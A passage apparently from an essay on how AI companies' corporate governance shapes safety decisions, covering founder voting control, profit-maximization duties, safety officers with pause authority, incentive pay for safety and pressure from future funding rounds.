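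A buyer may pay a high premium partly or wholly for reasons other than ending restraint. The buyer might save $30 billion by combining two sets of data centers and gain only $10 billion by releasing models sooner. Or the buyer might be overpaying. Elhauge's inference also depends on the market price reflecting what the company is worth, which is doubtful when investors cannot see its unreleased models. A manager who knows about a serious flaw may judge the risk better than the market or the buyer.

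Delaware's courts have accepted a version of this argument. In 1990, in *Paramount v. Time*, the state's Supreme Court upheld the decision by Time's directors to block a bid of $200 a share, although the shares had been trading at $126. Elhauge finds it remarkable that the court trusted managers over the market even when shareholders wanted to sell. The ruling protects both directors who are bad at their jobs and those who have good private reasons to refuse a bid, including a safety concern.

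Activists and hostile bidders can do little at a company whose founders hold most of the votes. At Anthropic, a buyer would need the founders' cooperation and probably the trust's. The founders might be tempted, since a price 50% above the $83 offer price would add about $10 billion to the value of each co-founder's stake. Selling could be easier to justify if they kept their pledge to give most of the money to charity.

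### An end date for founder control

A company can limit founder control by setting a date on which special voting shares become ordinary shares. Investors would then have the votes to replace a founder or heir who had become reckless or incompetent. At Meta, such a rule could eventually have given more power to the shareholders who wanted better protection for children. But it would also let investors replace a founder who was holding back a dangerous model.

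The right date for ending founder control is hard to choose in advance. If it were set for 2033, investors might gain power just as the company's models became most dangerous. A founder who expected to lose control within a year could rush to release a model she cared about, or use her remaining votes to make safety rules harder to change. Founders would normally also have to agree to the date, since they control the vote that could add it to the charter.

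Anthropic has no such date, but the founders' special share disappears if too many of them leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after that. So an end date alone would give the trust more influence than he thinks it has now, and investors would gain less than they would at Meta.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call the supermajority vote to remove Anthropic's trustees a "kill switch". If this power survived the listing, investors could use it more easily without the founders' votes to overcome. Ending founder control could therefore strengthen the trust or be the first step toward abolishing it.

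### A legal duty to maximize profit

Legislators could require managers to maximize profit and let shareholders sue those who did not. The duty would have little effect unless courts stopped deferring to directors under the business judgment rule. A judge might then have to decide whether a $1 billion delay reduced the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point or three. The delay would be illegal if the reduction were one point, which would save $500 million in expected losses, and required if it were three, which would save $1.5 billion.

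Open restraint would disappear first, because managers who declared it would be admitting to breaking the law. Hidden restraint might survive if judges could not work out what it cost. Managers who were cautious only for the company's sake could still lose in court, because a judge might misunderstand the tests.

The duty could also fail to stop some of the spending investors dislike most. Managers can defend generous pay and stock options as necessary to attract talent, but they would find it harder to connect public-spirited conduct to profit. Elhauge therefore expects the duty to push managers toward enriching themselves and away from helping others. For example, a chief executive might have to cancel a $50 million safety program while keeping a pay package of the same size.

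Investors could sue a founder who held most of the votes, even though they could not outvote the founder. Legislators would also have to decide whether to exempt public benefit corporations. Private companies might avoid these lawsuits by asking investors to promise not to sue. Weiss notes that Delaware startups can already use such promises to protect directors.

Companies could try to write the duty into their charters. Elhauge wrote in 2005 that they had not done so, while 90% had adopted provisions protecting managers from liability for carelessness. This suggests that investors did not think the duty was worth having, though managers usually propose charter changes and may not have offered investors the choice.

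### Keeping investors out of safety decisions

A middle course would leave investors in charge of ordinary business and give someone else the final say on safety. Investors could still dismiss a chief executive for buying jets or running the company badly, but they could not overrule a decision to keep testing a dangerous model. OpenAI's rule that directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety matters is one attempt at this, though a company could protect safety decisions without a foundation or special voting shares.

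Sharma's proposals for a named pause authority, recorded overrides and a 90-day budget would help put this into practice. He also wants a responsible board committee to hear promptly about any overrides, require a plan to fix the problem and impose clear consequences for unauthorized ones.

Multitask theory supports making a separate person responsible for safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, and should make a single worker responsible for each task. Employers can then give the first worker strong incentives without drawing effort away from the hard-to-measure tasks. They can also use constraints instead of incentive pay when performance is hard to measure. At an AI company, the head of sales could earn large bonuses while a safety officer on a fixed salary decided whether a model was ready.

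A safety officer would need much less courage to order a pause than the chief executive in the earlier example, because she would bear none of the company's loss. If the order added 5 percentage points to her risk of losing a job worth $5 million to her, it would cost her an expected $250,000, compared with $50 million for the chief executive. The board could lower her risk by requiring the trust's consent to dismiss her.

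Anthropic only partly separates the two jobs, because its chief executive and its safety officer share most final decisions about risk. The chief executive has a large stake in the company and is responsible for its growth, so he has more reason than a salaried officer to want a launch. But he can also weigh the safety officer's concerns against the company's other work.

An officer who loses nothing from a delay may order too many delays. Boards could limit this by letting her pause a release for up to 30 days on her own authority and requiring directors to approve any longer pause. Directors who refused would have to record their reasons. After an accident, a clear record would make it hard for them to claim that nobody had warned them, which gives them another reason to take a warning seriously.

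Customers could strengthen these rules. Sharma suggests that companies buying AI negotiate the right to be told when promised protections change, to have problems fixed and, where feasible, to end the contract. A chief executive who overrode a pause could then lose sales as well as gain them. This would help most with failures customers can notice. A bank, for example, may not drop its AI supplier over a small increase in the chance of a distant catastrophe.

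### What counts as a safety decision

Unlike release decisions, many choices that affect safety look like ordinary business. Suppose investors cannot overrule a release decision but can insist on cutting costs by 15%, and the chief executive meets the target by dismissing half the safety team. The officer who oversees releases can still block one, but she has fewer people to find the problems that would justify doing so.

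If a company shields too many decisions from investor pressure, it will bring back the slack that investors wanted to remove. A manager could blame a late product, an expensive office or a weak quarter on a safety decision. The company could try to prevent this by listing the protected decisions in advance, such as releasing models above a certain capability, securing their weights and setting the safety team's budget. An independent committee could settle disputes, but it would have to understand the technology and resist pressure from both managers and investors.

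### Paying for safety

Boards could also tie part of executives' pay to safety. This would make safety work more attractive relative to work on profit, but only if the board can measure it. If executives earn money for the number of flaws their teams fix, the teams may fix fifty easy ones and leave a dangerous one unfixed. If a bonus depends on having no reported incidents, employees have a reason not to report them.

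Paying executives a bonus when no catastrophe occurs would hardly change their decisions. Suppose a chief executive gets $10 million if the year passes without a catastrophe, and she cuts safety tests, which raises the chance of one from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. Her expected bonus falls by only $10,000, and an earlier launch could easily earn her more than that. She might also care little about losing a bonus in a catastrophe severe enough to threaten her life.

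Fried and Reiter argue that companies cannot design pay to make guardians pursue a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity. Incentive pay is more promising for narrower tasks. A board could pay for passing a surprise security test by outside experts, which would be hard to prepare for without improving security. It could also hold back bonuses for several years and cancel them if it discovered an executive had hidden a problem. For safety work that nobody can measure well, the board may do better to reduce the bonus for profit. Investors would then have to accept that executives might work less hard on profit.

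### The next round of funding

Even a well-protected safety officer needs the company to survive. Investors who cannot overrule a pause can still refuse to provide more money, or ask for a larger share of the company in return. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion needs to raise another $50 billion. The new investors would own about 9.1% of it. If they thought its safety rules reduced its value by a fifth, they would ask for about 11.1%. Existing shareholders, including employees, would then own a smaller share, and might want to weaken the rules before the next funding round.

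In a shorter article also titled *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss suggests that unusual company structures may be better at advertising safety than enforcing it. Funding pressure could cause this even if the founders were sincere. They might keep the safety officer's title and formal powers but learn to avoid giving her a reason to use them.

Competition makes the problem worse. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to take the opportunities that guarded companies give up. Investors could then move their money to the less careful company. A rule covering all developers would make this harder, at least in the countries that enforced it.

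A company is in the strongest position when it does not need money soon. With the cash from its share sale, Anthropic could give a safety officer secure authority, set aside money for delays and make those arrangements hard to reverse before it next has to raise money from investors.
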